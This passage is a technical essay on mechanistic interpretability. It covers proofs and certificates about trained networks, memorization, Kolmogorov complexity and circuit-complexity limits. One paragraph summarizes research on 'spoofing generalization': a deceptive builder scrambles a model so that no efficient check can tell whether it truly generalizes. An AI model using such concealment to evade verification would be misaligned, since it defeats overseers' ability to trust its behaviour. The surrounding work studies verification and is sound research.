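Merullo and colleagues approximated the curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated it exactly for each layer of a smaller image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set, so the network had to memorize them. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real images, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

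The data used to calculate the curvature also mattered. In a classifier trained on data with 10% wrong labels, the method separated memorized from general information well when Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labeled images for this calculation. The separation broke down when they used the full training set and edited all the layers together. This makes the method harder to use in practice, because someone looking for what a network has memorized usually doesn't have a list of the memorized examples to exclude.

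In one experiment, removing memorized content improved performance on new problems. The researchers trained a small transformer to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in its input. It first got better at rules it had not seen, then got worse as it memorized the limited set of rules used in training. Keeping only the high-curvature directions in one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance but made the model worse at the memorized rules. The same edit to the attention layer in that part of the network reduced performance on both unseen and memorized rules.

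Eichin and colleagues found support for a similar conclusion without using curvature to choose weights. They calculated how each training update changed the model's predictions on memorized passages. For passages appearing at most five times in the training data, updates from other text had almost no effect on average, which suggests that the model stored them in directions it seldom used for anything else. For more frequent passages, other updates tended to undo the memorization, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them.

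Eichin and colleagues also found that altering a small set of influential parameters could stop the finished model from reproducing memorized passages. Most of these parameters were in the lower layers of the Pythia models, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results in late layers of OLMo-2. The location of memorized content may therefore depend on the model or on the method used to find it.

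## Shortening proofs about trained networks, and the parts that resist

Removing weights can show which behaviors depend on them, but not whether the remaining behavior has a short explanation. A more direct test is to write a short proof about a trained network and see how much of the network still needs case-by-case checking. Gross and colleagues did this for 151 of their largest-of-four transformers, trained the same way from different random seeds. Each network saw 384,000 random sequences during training, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, but the average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. Nearly all of the correct answers were for sequences the network had never seen, so it must have learned something like a rule.

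### How the networks find the largest number

An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then passes on a weighted average of information about the tokens. In these networks, each number's score is about 1.24 higher than the score of the next smaller number. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one.

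The network attends to the largest number and copies it. In the sequence 12, 47, 30, 50, for example, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47, and about 98% of the total. The head therefore passes on information almost entirely about the 50, which raises the score for the output 50 more than the score for any other output.

The network has one layer and no MLP, so we can rewrite it exactly as five tables, each computed by multiplying weight matrices.

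| Table | Entries | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attention by number | 64 × 64 | How strongly the last number in the sequence attends to each number |
| Attention by position | 64 × 4 | Adjustment for where a number stands in the sequence |
| Copying by number | 64 × 64 | How an attended number changes the score of each output |
| Copying by position | 4 × 64 | Adjustment for where the attended number stands |
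| Direct path | 64 × 64 | How the last number changes the score of each output without attention |

Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the first table into patterns of decreasing strength. The strongest pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, gives larger numbers more attention, whatever the last number is. Setting the attention-by-position table to zero left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. In the copying table, the correct output has the highest entry in its row for every number above about 6. The exceptions hardly matter, because only about 0.01% of sequences contain no larger number.

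### From a list of inputs to five tables

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values a proof must still compute after we grant its structural assumptions. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that returns 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, which gives 64^5 = 2^30 free values. Once we know the network consists of five tables, the only free values left are their 12,800 entries, or about 2^14.

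Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. This section names the three main types after how the computation they require grows with vocabulary size. The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with powers of two rounded.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
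| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because attention produces a weighted average, which can't be more extreme than the most extreme value in it. For the sequence 30, 40, 50, 20, the proof checks related sequences that keep the 50 and the final 20 but otherwise contain only 30s or only 40s, such as 30, 30, 50, 20 and 40, 40, 50, 20. If the network outputs 50 on all of these, it must also output 50 on the original sequence.

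The proof also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order separately. This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. Each case takes little computation because the five tables have to be computed only once.

Any sequence that the proof can't certify counts as wrong. The cubic guarantee is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so the average network is right on about 770,000 sequences that the method can't certify.

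To stay sub-cubic, the proof can't check every combination of largest number, last number and other number, so it pools all the numbers that are at least a certain distance below the largest and assumes the worst contribution from any of them. The learned mechanism makes this possible. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying typically gives the correct output an advantage of at least 7 points over any other. A smaller number with the same attention could favor a wrong output by about 43 points. A number one step below the largest gets about a third of the attention, which reduces its effect to 13 points, still more than 7. Three steps below, the effect is only about 1 point, so it no longer matters which number it is.

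For this network, relying on such gaps meant giving up on about 6.9% of sequences, in which the second-largest number is too close to the largest. Other losses come from considering parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 5 points for some numbers and subtracts 5 for others, and a second part does the opposite. Their sum is always zero, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

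Most of the reduction in unexplained dimensionality comes from the first step, splitting the network into tables. The sub-cubic proof uses much more knowledge of the mechanism and a sixteenth of the computation, but only halves the number of free values.

Unexplained dimensionality counts the values that a proof has to look up, including those that could be worked out from others, so it is not a description length. The cubic proof has 12,800 free values, more than the network's 8,320 parameters, even though the parameters determine all of them. Each of the large tables comes from multiplying matrices through a bottleneck of 32 numbers, so its 4,096 entries can't vary independently.

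### Longer sequences

The advantage over enumeration grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling estimated the true accuracy at about 99.5%.

The computation stays manageable because going from four numbers to 20 adds 16 positions, which enlarges the two position tables but not the three 64 × 64 tables. The total rises from 12,800 entries to 14,848, while the free values in the brute-force proof rise from 2^30 to 2^126. The guarantee weakens from 95.3% for four numbers to 94.1% for five, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20.

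These results show that a proof about a trained network can be far shorter than the network's truth table. However, the task has an obvious short rule, and Gross and colleagues chose it for its simplicity.

### What would not shrink

The copying table was the main obstacle to a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues could replace most of the attention table with one pattern, but they found no efficient way to bound the copying table without multiplying out its matrices in full. They suggest that the parts they could not shorten are parts they did not understand, and give this table as an example.

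The two tables serve different purposes. Attention only has to rank the numbers by size, which a single pattern can do. Perfect copying would need 64 independent patterns, one for each number, but the bottleneck allows only 32. The network has to fit the numbers into this smaller space while still giving the correct output the highest score in nearly every row. "It copies" describes the result correctly but doesn't explain how the network does this.

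The second obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The attention table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, which left four matrices whose entries looked like random noise. They needed to know how much the product of these remaining matrices could change the attention scores.

The table below gives bounds for one network. One step up in a number's size corresponds to about 6.9 on this scale, so the last column gives each error in steps.

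| How the error is bounded | Largest possible error | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplying out some and bounding the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Using the strongest remaining pattern in each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Combining bounds in time proportional to the number of parameters | 97 | 14 |
| Using the overall size of the entries in each matrix | 2,732 | 396 |

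All five rows of the table are for the same weights. The real error is too small to confuse even neighboring numbers, but the last bound allows an error of 396 steps, although the numbers span only 63.

The bounds differ because random errors mostly cancel, while a worst-case bound has to allow for all of them adding in the same direction. The sum of 100 random signs is typically around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When several matrices are multiplied together, these worst-case error bounds multiply too. Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless error and expect it to be a general difficulty for proofs of this kind.

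The guarantees depended heavily on how each part of the network was handled. Handling the attention error by multiplying out some of the matrices gave an average guarantee of 67.5%. Using only the fast bound, which takes time proportional to the number of parameters, gave 31.6%. One crude treatment of the direct path guaranteed only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, fewer than the 64 that repeat a single number four times. A better treatment of that path raised the guarantee to 63.3% with about the same amount of computation.

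The leftovers may not be pure noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random values of the same overall distribution, the largest error was about 1.31, roughly four standard deviations below the real network's 1.85. The real errors tended to be greater for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that training tolerates more error there because, when the largest number is high, the second-largest is more likely to be well below it.

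### A short rule in noisy weights

All 151 networks follow the same one-line rule on almost every input, so the long proofs do not show that they compute complicated functions. Any random detail in their weights has almost no effect on the answers, but a proof about a particular network must still deal with that detail to establish that those weights follow the rule.

We can make this part of the task harder without changing the function, for example by scrambling the query matrix and undoing the change in the key matrix. A bound that measures the two matrices separately can then become arbitrarily bad, because it doesn't account for the changes cancelling. Someone who saw only the resulting guarantee might conclude that the scrambled network was less compressible, although its truth table would be identical.

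The proofs also don't set a lower limit on proof length. Each of the 102 strategies shows that a proof of a certain length exists, but a better idea could always lead to a shorter one. Gross and colleagues do speculate that in many networks there is no short explanation a person could understand for why random errors don't accumulate. If so, the shortest sound proof might have to multiply out the matrices even when the network's function is simple. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical errors, which would give tighter estimates but would no longer be sound.

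Evidence suggests that the quality of the guarantee depends on how well the explanation fits the weights. Among proofs that replaced the attention table with its strongest pattern, the guarantee was generally higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. In one group of these proofs, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks. Other causes, such as errors in the copying table, must account for the rest.

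### Facts that follow from no rule

When a network looks up unrelated facts, there may be no rule to find. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports played by 1,500 athletes. The team traced the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons by disabling parts of the model. These layers reliably produced the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name, but the team could not fully explain how.

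The team then argued that this failure was to be expected. An interpretable computation normally passes through intermediate steps that mean something, such as detecting a vertical edge before recognizing an object. Edges are useful because many images contain them and they help to classify new ones. In pure memorization, the facts are unrelated, so by definition no shared property of the inputs helps to predict the answer.

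The remaining properties are those of individual inputs, such as "this is LeBron James". We can always describe a neuron in these terms by listing its activity for every athlete, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. This description is exact, but it applies to any network on a finite set of inputs. Google DeepMind claims that pure memorization has no better description.

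The evidence from Pythia is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. The team found some shared properties in the five layers, such as whether an athlete's first name is George, but these gave little information about the sport. They seem to be present because connections around each layer carry information forward whether or not the layer uses it.

The athletes were also an imperfect example of pure memorization. The last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the team thought the model might also use clues to a name's cultural origin. They describe tasks like this as memorization with rules of thumb. English plurals are a simpler example, since adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. For such tasks, interpretable steps could account for the rule of thumb, and a table would only have to cover the exceptions.

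The argument also depends on what we want to explain. In the retrieval scheme of Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, each label is the parity of certain positions in a stored string. The scheme is easy to follow, although the stored string is as incompressible as the labels. Pure lookup can therefore have a mechanism we understand, even though its data can't be explained. The Google DeepMind team allows for this, suggesting for example that each neuron might act as a weak, independent guess and that the network might add up the guesses. They had no efficient way to search for such structures, and were unsure what use one would be without meaningful intermediate steps.

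The later weight-removal experiment by Merullo and colleagues damaged recall of company chief executives far more than recall of countries' largest cities. Neither kind of fact follows an obvious rule, so the result suggests that factual recall may not be a single kind of task. Networks may store common facts differently from rare ones, and an argument about pure lookup may not describe both equally well.

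Counting does not explain why the model's recall of athletes' sports was so hard to interpret. The table of answers is incompressible but small, and the difficulty lies in explaining how so many weights reproduce it. If there were three equally common sports and no patterns, the 1,500 answers would take about 2,400 bits. The five layers have about 20 neurons for each of those bits, although they also do other work. A brute-force proof that the model gives the right sport for all 1,500 athletes would need only 1,500 runs.

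### Opening the MLP

The largest-of-four networks have no MLP, where much of a language model's computation takes place. *Modular addition without black-boxes* studied MLPs in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. These networks have 512 MLP neurons and add all 3,481 pairs correctly.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and score each possible answer c with waves that peak when c equals a + b. They knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but had checked the step between by running it on every input. The new explanation treats the layer as a way of approximating an integral:

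∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in the usual approximation to the area under a curve. Its input weights determine the angle φ at which it measures the height of the curve, and its output weights determine the width of the rectangle.

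We can bound the error of this approximation for all inputs at once with a single sum over the neurons, instead of running the network on every pair of numbers. This works because the curve has a limited slope, so its height can't change much across a narrow rectangle, and the limit on that change is the same for every a, b and c.

For the network studied in most detail, this sum bounded the error at 48% to 70% of the size of the signal, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is too large because it ignores cancellation, where too much area in one place can make up for too little next to it. The same problem enlarged the errors in the attention table.

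In 100 of the 151 networks trained on the task, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires. These networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the approximation was accurate for 82% of them. In the accurate cases, the median bound was 40% of the signal, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

These figures bound the error in one layer but do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. An error of 40% could still give a wrong answer the highest score. The work measures compression by the time needed to check a bound, so its results are hard to compare directly with an unexplained dimensionality.

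The same study found that a small component of a network can look like error and still have a function. The main signal becomes very weak for certain pairs of numbers, but the network's output scores hardly weaken, contrary to what the explanation so far predicted. Most neurons also carry a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, and it strengthens the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

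### Using symmetry to check a whole network

Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees for complete networks, including their nonlinear layer. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

According to their explanation, the neurons correspond to pairs of vectors that the group's elements permute. In an idealized network that followed this pattern exactly, all input pairs would be equivalent by symmetry, so the verifier needs to run it only once to find how far the correct answer is ahead of the others.

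Checking a real network against its idealized version took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest.

Many of the failures occurred because the symmetry argument no longer applied. In some networks, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group varied between them. Others lacked neurons for some of the required pairs. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

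The proofs also helped to compare explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two earlier groups had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for networks trained on this task. Wu and colleagues turned one of these into a verifier, using the observation that each neuron responds equally to whole blocks of rearrangements. The verifier could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. The observation was correct, but it left too many weights undetermined, and the verifier had to use worst-case values for them. Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a less pessimistic proof might have guaranteed a higher accuracy.

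### Language models

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to produce such proofs automatically for small language models. A crosscoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity at many layers as a combination of a few features from a shared list. The proof tracks these features through the model and bounds the difference between the real activity and the crosscoder's version at each layer.

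Errors accumulate here too. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of K, an error of ε in its input can become Kε in its output, and the layer adds its own approximation error. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

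Part of the error at each layer comes from features that affect the same neuron. A nonlinear neuron's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone, so a proof that considers features separately must allow for the difference. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a penalty on interactions during training raised this to 80% but increased the error in reconstructing the model's activity by about 20%.

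The penalty makes the features easier to treat one at a time, and the unexplained part shrank in MLP layers. But it did not produce a meaningful bound for a full language model, even a very small one. The explicit formula for interactions covers only MLP layers, and attention needs its own treatment.

The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also avoid handwritten proofs, but they certify only that a subset of a vision model's components agrees with the full model near chosen inputs, not that the model is accurate over all inputs. They find this subset by removing components one at a time.

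Such a search can stop too early. In one example, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network outputs their XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂, and removing both copies together leaves the function unchanged. But removing any single component changes it, so a search that tries one removal at a time keeps all three.

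## Judging a claim that a behavior has no short certificate

A search for a short certificate may fail because none exists or because the search was too narrow. The counting theorem shows that nearly all functions lack short certificates, but not which ones, so a claim that a particular network has none needs other evidence.

### Chaitin's theorem

To prove that a table has no short description, we have to rule out every short program, and some programs run for so long that we can't tell whether they will ever print anything. We can run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the table so far. This length eventually falls to the table's Kolmogorov complexity, but there is no general method for determining when it has.

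No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. We could then add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some number much larger than the length of the extended program. The extended program would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin adapted this argument to establish a limit on what can be proved in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, such as the standard axioms of mathematics.

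1. For some number L, write a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one that concludes "the complexity of x is greater than L" for a particular string x. The program then prints x and stops.
2. This program consists of a proof checker, a loop and the number L. Writing L takes only about 2 × log2 L bits, even with a marker for where it ends, and the rest has a fixed length. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits.
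3. Suppose the system contains such a proof. The program finds it and prints x, so the complexity of x is less than L and the proved statement is false.
4. The system can also prove that the statement is false, by tracing the program's run step by step until it prints x. It would then prove both a statement and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do.

So the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above L. If everything in the program except L takes 100,000 bits, L = 101,000 is large enough. Nearly every truth table with 21 input bits has complexity close to 2,097,152 bits, but the system can't prove that any one of them exceeds 101,000.

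Adding axioms doesn't help much. We could fill in a table with coin flips and adopt the axiom that the table's complexity is more than two million bits. The axiom would almost certainly be true, but our only reason to believe it would be the coin flips. The new proof checker would also have to contain the table, which would raise the limit L by about two million bits.

Chaitin's theorem concerns programs that can run for any length of time. If the checker always finishes, we can in principle try every short string and see whether the checker accepts any of them. There are about two trillion strings of up to 40 bits, so a fast checker could test them all. Trying every string of up to 400 bits is impossible in practice. People who claim that a real network has no short certificate have usually tried only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

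When a compressor or an attempt at interpretation fails, this shows only that one method found no short description. Ordinary file compression, for example, cannot shrink the binary digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

### Pseudorandom functions

Some functions have short descriptions that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can detect. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each selected by a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute any row of the table quickly. Someone without the key can look up whichever rows they like, but no efficient test can distinguish the table from coin flips. More precisely, for a key u of n bits and any efficient randomized test A, the difference

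|Pr[A accepts the function with key u] − Pr[A accepts a random function]|

must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator expands a 128-bit string into 256 bits that look random. We start with the key as our string and read the input one bit at a time. For each input bit, we apply the generator to the current string and keep the first half of the result if the bit is 0 or the second half if it is 1. After the last input bit, we output the first bit of the remaining string. A 30-bit input takes only 30 applications of the generator, but the full truth table has more than a billion entries. A test that could distinguish that table from coin flips could also be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

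If the program and key take 10,000 bits, they describe a table about 100,000 times as long. Coin flips would almost never produce such a table, because the 2^128 keys give at most 2^128 of the 2^1,073,741,824 possible tables. Trying every key would expose the pattern, but nobody can try 2^128 keys.

A table that passes every statistical test may still have a description of a kilobyte or two. This applies to neural networks too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute pseudorandom functions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

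Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a key that matched the observed rows, so proving that pseudorandom functions exist would prove that P and NP differ. Whether they differ was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted ETH. The refutation doesn't rule out pseudorandom functions, which only have to resist tests that run in polynomial time.

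Having the network's weights may not be enough to tell a rule from memorized answers either. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, consider someone who releases a model that fits its training data perfectly. With probability 1/2 the model is right on every valid input, and otherwise it does no better than guessing on inputs outside the training set. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm given the training data and the model's code can tell which kind of model it has with more than 67% accuracy.

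In Moitra and colleagues' construction, every valid input carries a digital signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can make a new one. The model's code is scrambled so that nobody can work out what the model does on an input whose signature they have never seen. The researchers also prove a weaker version without cryptographic assumptions, in which the person building the model has more computing time than the person testing it.

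These results assume that the builder is deliberately deceptive and that the tester has no fresh data. With fresh data, anyone could measure the model's accuracy directly. The results show that no efficient method can work on every model, but they don't show that ordinary training produces models like these.

### The minimum circuit size problem

The obstacle Chaitin identified applies to programs but not to circuits, because every circuit finishes. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a complete truth table and a number s, whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the table.

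If the answer is yes, the circuit is a certificate that a checker can run on every row in time polynomial in the length of the table, so MCSP is in NP. If the answer is no, nobody knows of a comparable certificate. Huang, Ilango and Ren point out in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Meta-Complexity* (2023) that even deterministically producing one table for which the answer is certainly no requires proving a lower bound on circuit size.

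An efficient algorithm for MCSP would break every pseudorandom function, as Murray and Williams note in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*. Suppose a pseudorandom function on 30 input bits has a circuit of 100,000 gates. By Shannon's count, almost every table of that size needs more than 35 million. If we asked the algorithm whether 100,000 gates were enough, it would answer yes for the pseudorandom table and no for nearly every random one. (The key has to be long enough that reading the whole table still counts as efficient.)

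MCSP is therefore hard if pseudorandom functions exist, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In a March 2026 talk, *XOR-SE in PTIME*, Jackman called this a major question that had been open for at least 75 years. In October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased model, listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about MCSP. No solution had appeared by early December. Goldberg and colleagues report a similar gap for deciding whether a string has a short program that runs within a given time.

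The evidence on whether the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is NP-complete is mixed. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proved that satisfiability reduces to a version of MCSP in which circuits can query a shared random function. But Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that an approximate version is not NP-hard under reductions that also translate solutions. The approximate version could still be NP-hard under other kinds of reduction.

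More is known about partial tables, where only some of the rows matter. The problem here is to decide whether a small circuit fits a given set of labeled examples, which is closer to the situation of a trained network. According to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025), researchers first proved this problem hard by assuming ETH, and later proved it NP-hard under randomized reductions without assuming ETH. So unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms, no efficient method can decide for every set of examples whether a small circuit fits them.

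It may also be impossible to certify that a table is hard. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied efficient tests that accept at least half of all truth tables but reject every table with a small circuit. They called these tests natural properties and showed that none exist if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions do. Rudich then conjectured that no such test exists even if it also receives a certificate, which may be much longer than the table. Most tables need large circuits, but if he was right, no sound checker can confirm this for even half of all tables from certificates of any practical length.

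*The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* (2025) shows that, under a slightly stronger form of this conjecture, there is a circuit that expands short strings into much longer ones, and no proof system has short proofs that any particular long string lies outside the circuit's range. By the pigeonhole bound, nearly all long strings lie outside the range.

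Proofs about one chosen function can avoid this barrier. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson thinks the proofs avoid the barrier because they use diagonalization, which constructs a function that disagrees with each small circuit in turn. Diagonalization does not give us a test for the truth table of a given network.

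The best evidence that a particular table is incompressible is therefore usually how it was made. If someone fixed the decoder and then filled in the table with fair coin flips, the pigeonhole bound shows that a much shorter description is extremely unlikely to exist. The bound gives no such assurance for an identical table of unknown origin.

### Surprise accounting as a stopping rule

Someone trying to explain a trained network still has to decide when to stop looking for a shorter explanation. ARC's surprise accounting adds the bits in an explanation to the surprise it leaves, and its practical rule is to prefer the explanation with the smallest total.

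ARC's example is the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE, in which the bottom half turns out to compute the negation of the top.

| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOTs as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The paired ANDs and ORs as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

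The pattern of NOTs makes each input to the top half the opposite of the matching input to the bottom half, a correlation of −1. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so we treat them as random. If two matching gates differ, their outputs stay opposite, and if they are the same, the correlation disappears, so on average it halves at each of the three layers, to −0.125 at the final OR. This raises the expected share of TRUE outputs from 75%, for an OR of unrelated inputs, to 78.125%. The remaining surprise per output is log2(1/0.78125), or about 0.356 bits. Once we notice that every AND is paired with an OR, the correlation stays at −1 at every layer and no surprise remains.

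The middle step uses 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that. Someone who stopped searching when progress stalled would stop at 107 bits, even though one more observation would reduce the total to 23. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and working out the bottom half from it. That fixed seven gates and 15 places where a NOT could go, and the final OR was one more choice. Each choice had two options, so the construction used 23 bits of optimization, which matches the explanation's total.

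The match is less conclusive than it looks because ARC's construction is accidentally redundant, a possibility ARC allowed for. We can replace an AND with an OR, or the reverse, without changing what the circuit computes if we also add or remove a NOT on the gate's output and each of its inputs. The bottom half has seven gates, so 2^7 = 128 versions of it compute the negation of the top half. Noticing only that the bottom half negates the top therefore takes 15 bits instead of 22, and the total falls to 16.

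The amount of optimization also depends on how someone found the circuit. Suppose we draw the gates and NOTs at random in the same layout. Let p be the chance that two matching wires are never both FALSE. For the inputs, p is 1/2. If two matching gates are both ORs, it is enough for one of the two pairs of wires entering them to have this property. If one gate is an OR and the other an AND, both pairs need it, and if both are ANDs, the outputs can always both be FALSE. Random NOTs don't change the probabilities, so each layer replaces p with

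(1 − (1 − p)²)/4 + p²/2.

After three layers, p is 9.8%. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about one random circuit in 20 always outputs TRUE. Someone who kept drawing circuits until one worked would have used only about 4.3 bits of optimization.

For a trained network, we would have to estimate the optimization without such a simple formula. We can't calculate it from the number of training steps, because a step of gradient descent doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits of selection. We could estimate how often random weights would produce the behavior, but for most trained behaviors that is far too rare to measure by sampling. Treating the outputs as independent coin flips can also give a badly wrong estimate. For a random perceptron with seven inputs, it gives 128 bits of surprise for outputting 0 on every row, when the correct figure is seven.

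We also may not know that the behavior holds on every input. ARC suggests starting from a fact that sampling can establish, such as that a model misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million. We would look for the best explanation of that fact, then work out how likely misbehavior is if the explanation is right. In the circuit example, the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs probably shows that it does so on all of them.

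### Explanations that new evidence can overturn

The final explanation of ARC's circuit is also a proof, but surprise accounting doesn't require one. ARC's heuristic explanations rest on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, so their conclusions can change when someone finds more. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0s. Nobody has proved this, but it is a sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern.

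A heuristic explanation can assume that unexplained errors are unrelated and estimate their typical size, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. ARC applied this approach to one of the largest-of-four networks, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved guarantees were.

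A heuristic explanation can be wrong even if every calculation in it is correct. If a network contained a hidden component that reversed its output on one rare input, an explanation that left out that component could still predict the average almost perfectly. A low total surprise therefore doesn't amount to a short certificate, and we can't conclude from a high total surprise that no short certificate exists.

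### Five checks

These checks apply to any claim that a behavior has no short certificate. Their order matters because the result of an early check can make later ones unnecessary.

1. What does the certificate have to establish? Counting gives a minimum length when it must supply the function's outputs, but not when it only has to show that a network meets a specification or reaches an average score.
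2. What does the claim charge for? If it charges only for bits and the checker has the network, the checker can run every input with an empty certificate.
3. Which distribution did the function come from? A statement about most functions applies to a particular one only if someone drew it at random, or if there is separate evidence that it is typical.
4. Does the certificate have to be exact, and on which inputs? Allowing errors or leaving out inputs reduces the minimum.
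5. Does the checker have the network, or only its outputs? Limits on queries do not apply to a checker that can read the weights.

### A network trained on random labels

Suppose a network reproduces random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes, and someone claims that its behavior on those images has no short certificate. The claim is right if the certificate must supply the labels to a checker that has the images but not the network, because the labels contain about 166,000 bits and random labels almost never have a much shorter description.

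The full limit applies only if the labels came from a physical source of randomness. Experimenters usually generate random labels with software that starts from a short seed, so anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce all 50,000 labels from a few thousand bits. Without the seed, a good generator's labels may still be impossible to compress in practice.

If 10% of the labels may be wrong, the minimum falls to about 127,000 bits. The limit covers only the training images. It does not show that the network's outputs on other images are incompressible, because the labels and a deterministic training script determine those outputs too.

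A checker that has both the network and the labels needs no certificate, because it can run the network 50,000 times and compare the outputs with the labels. If the claim is only that at least 90% of the labels match, even a checker that can't see the weights needs 45,000 correct rows.

### A cryptographic hash

SHA-256 is a public function that turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits that look random. Its table for 30-bit inputs contains about 275 billion bits, and no known statistical test distinguishes them from coin flips. But a program of a few thousand characters computes every row, so a claim that the table has no short description is false. The designers of SHA-256 did not pick it at random from all functions, because they needed one short enough to run quickly.

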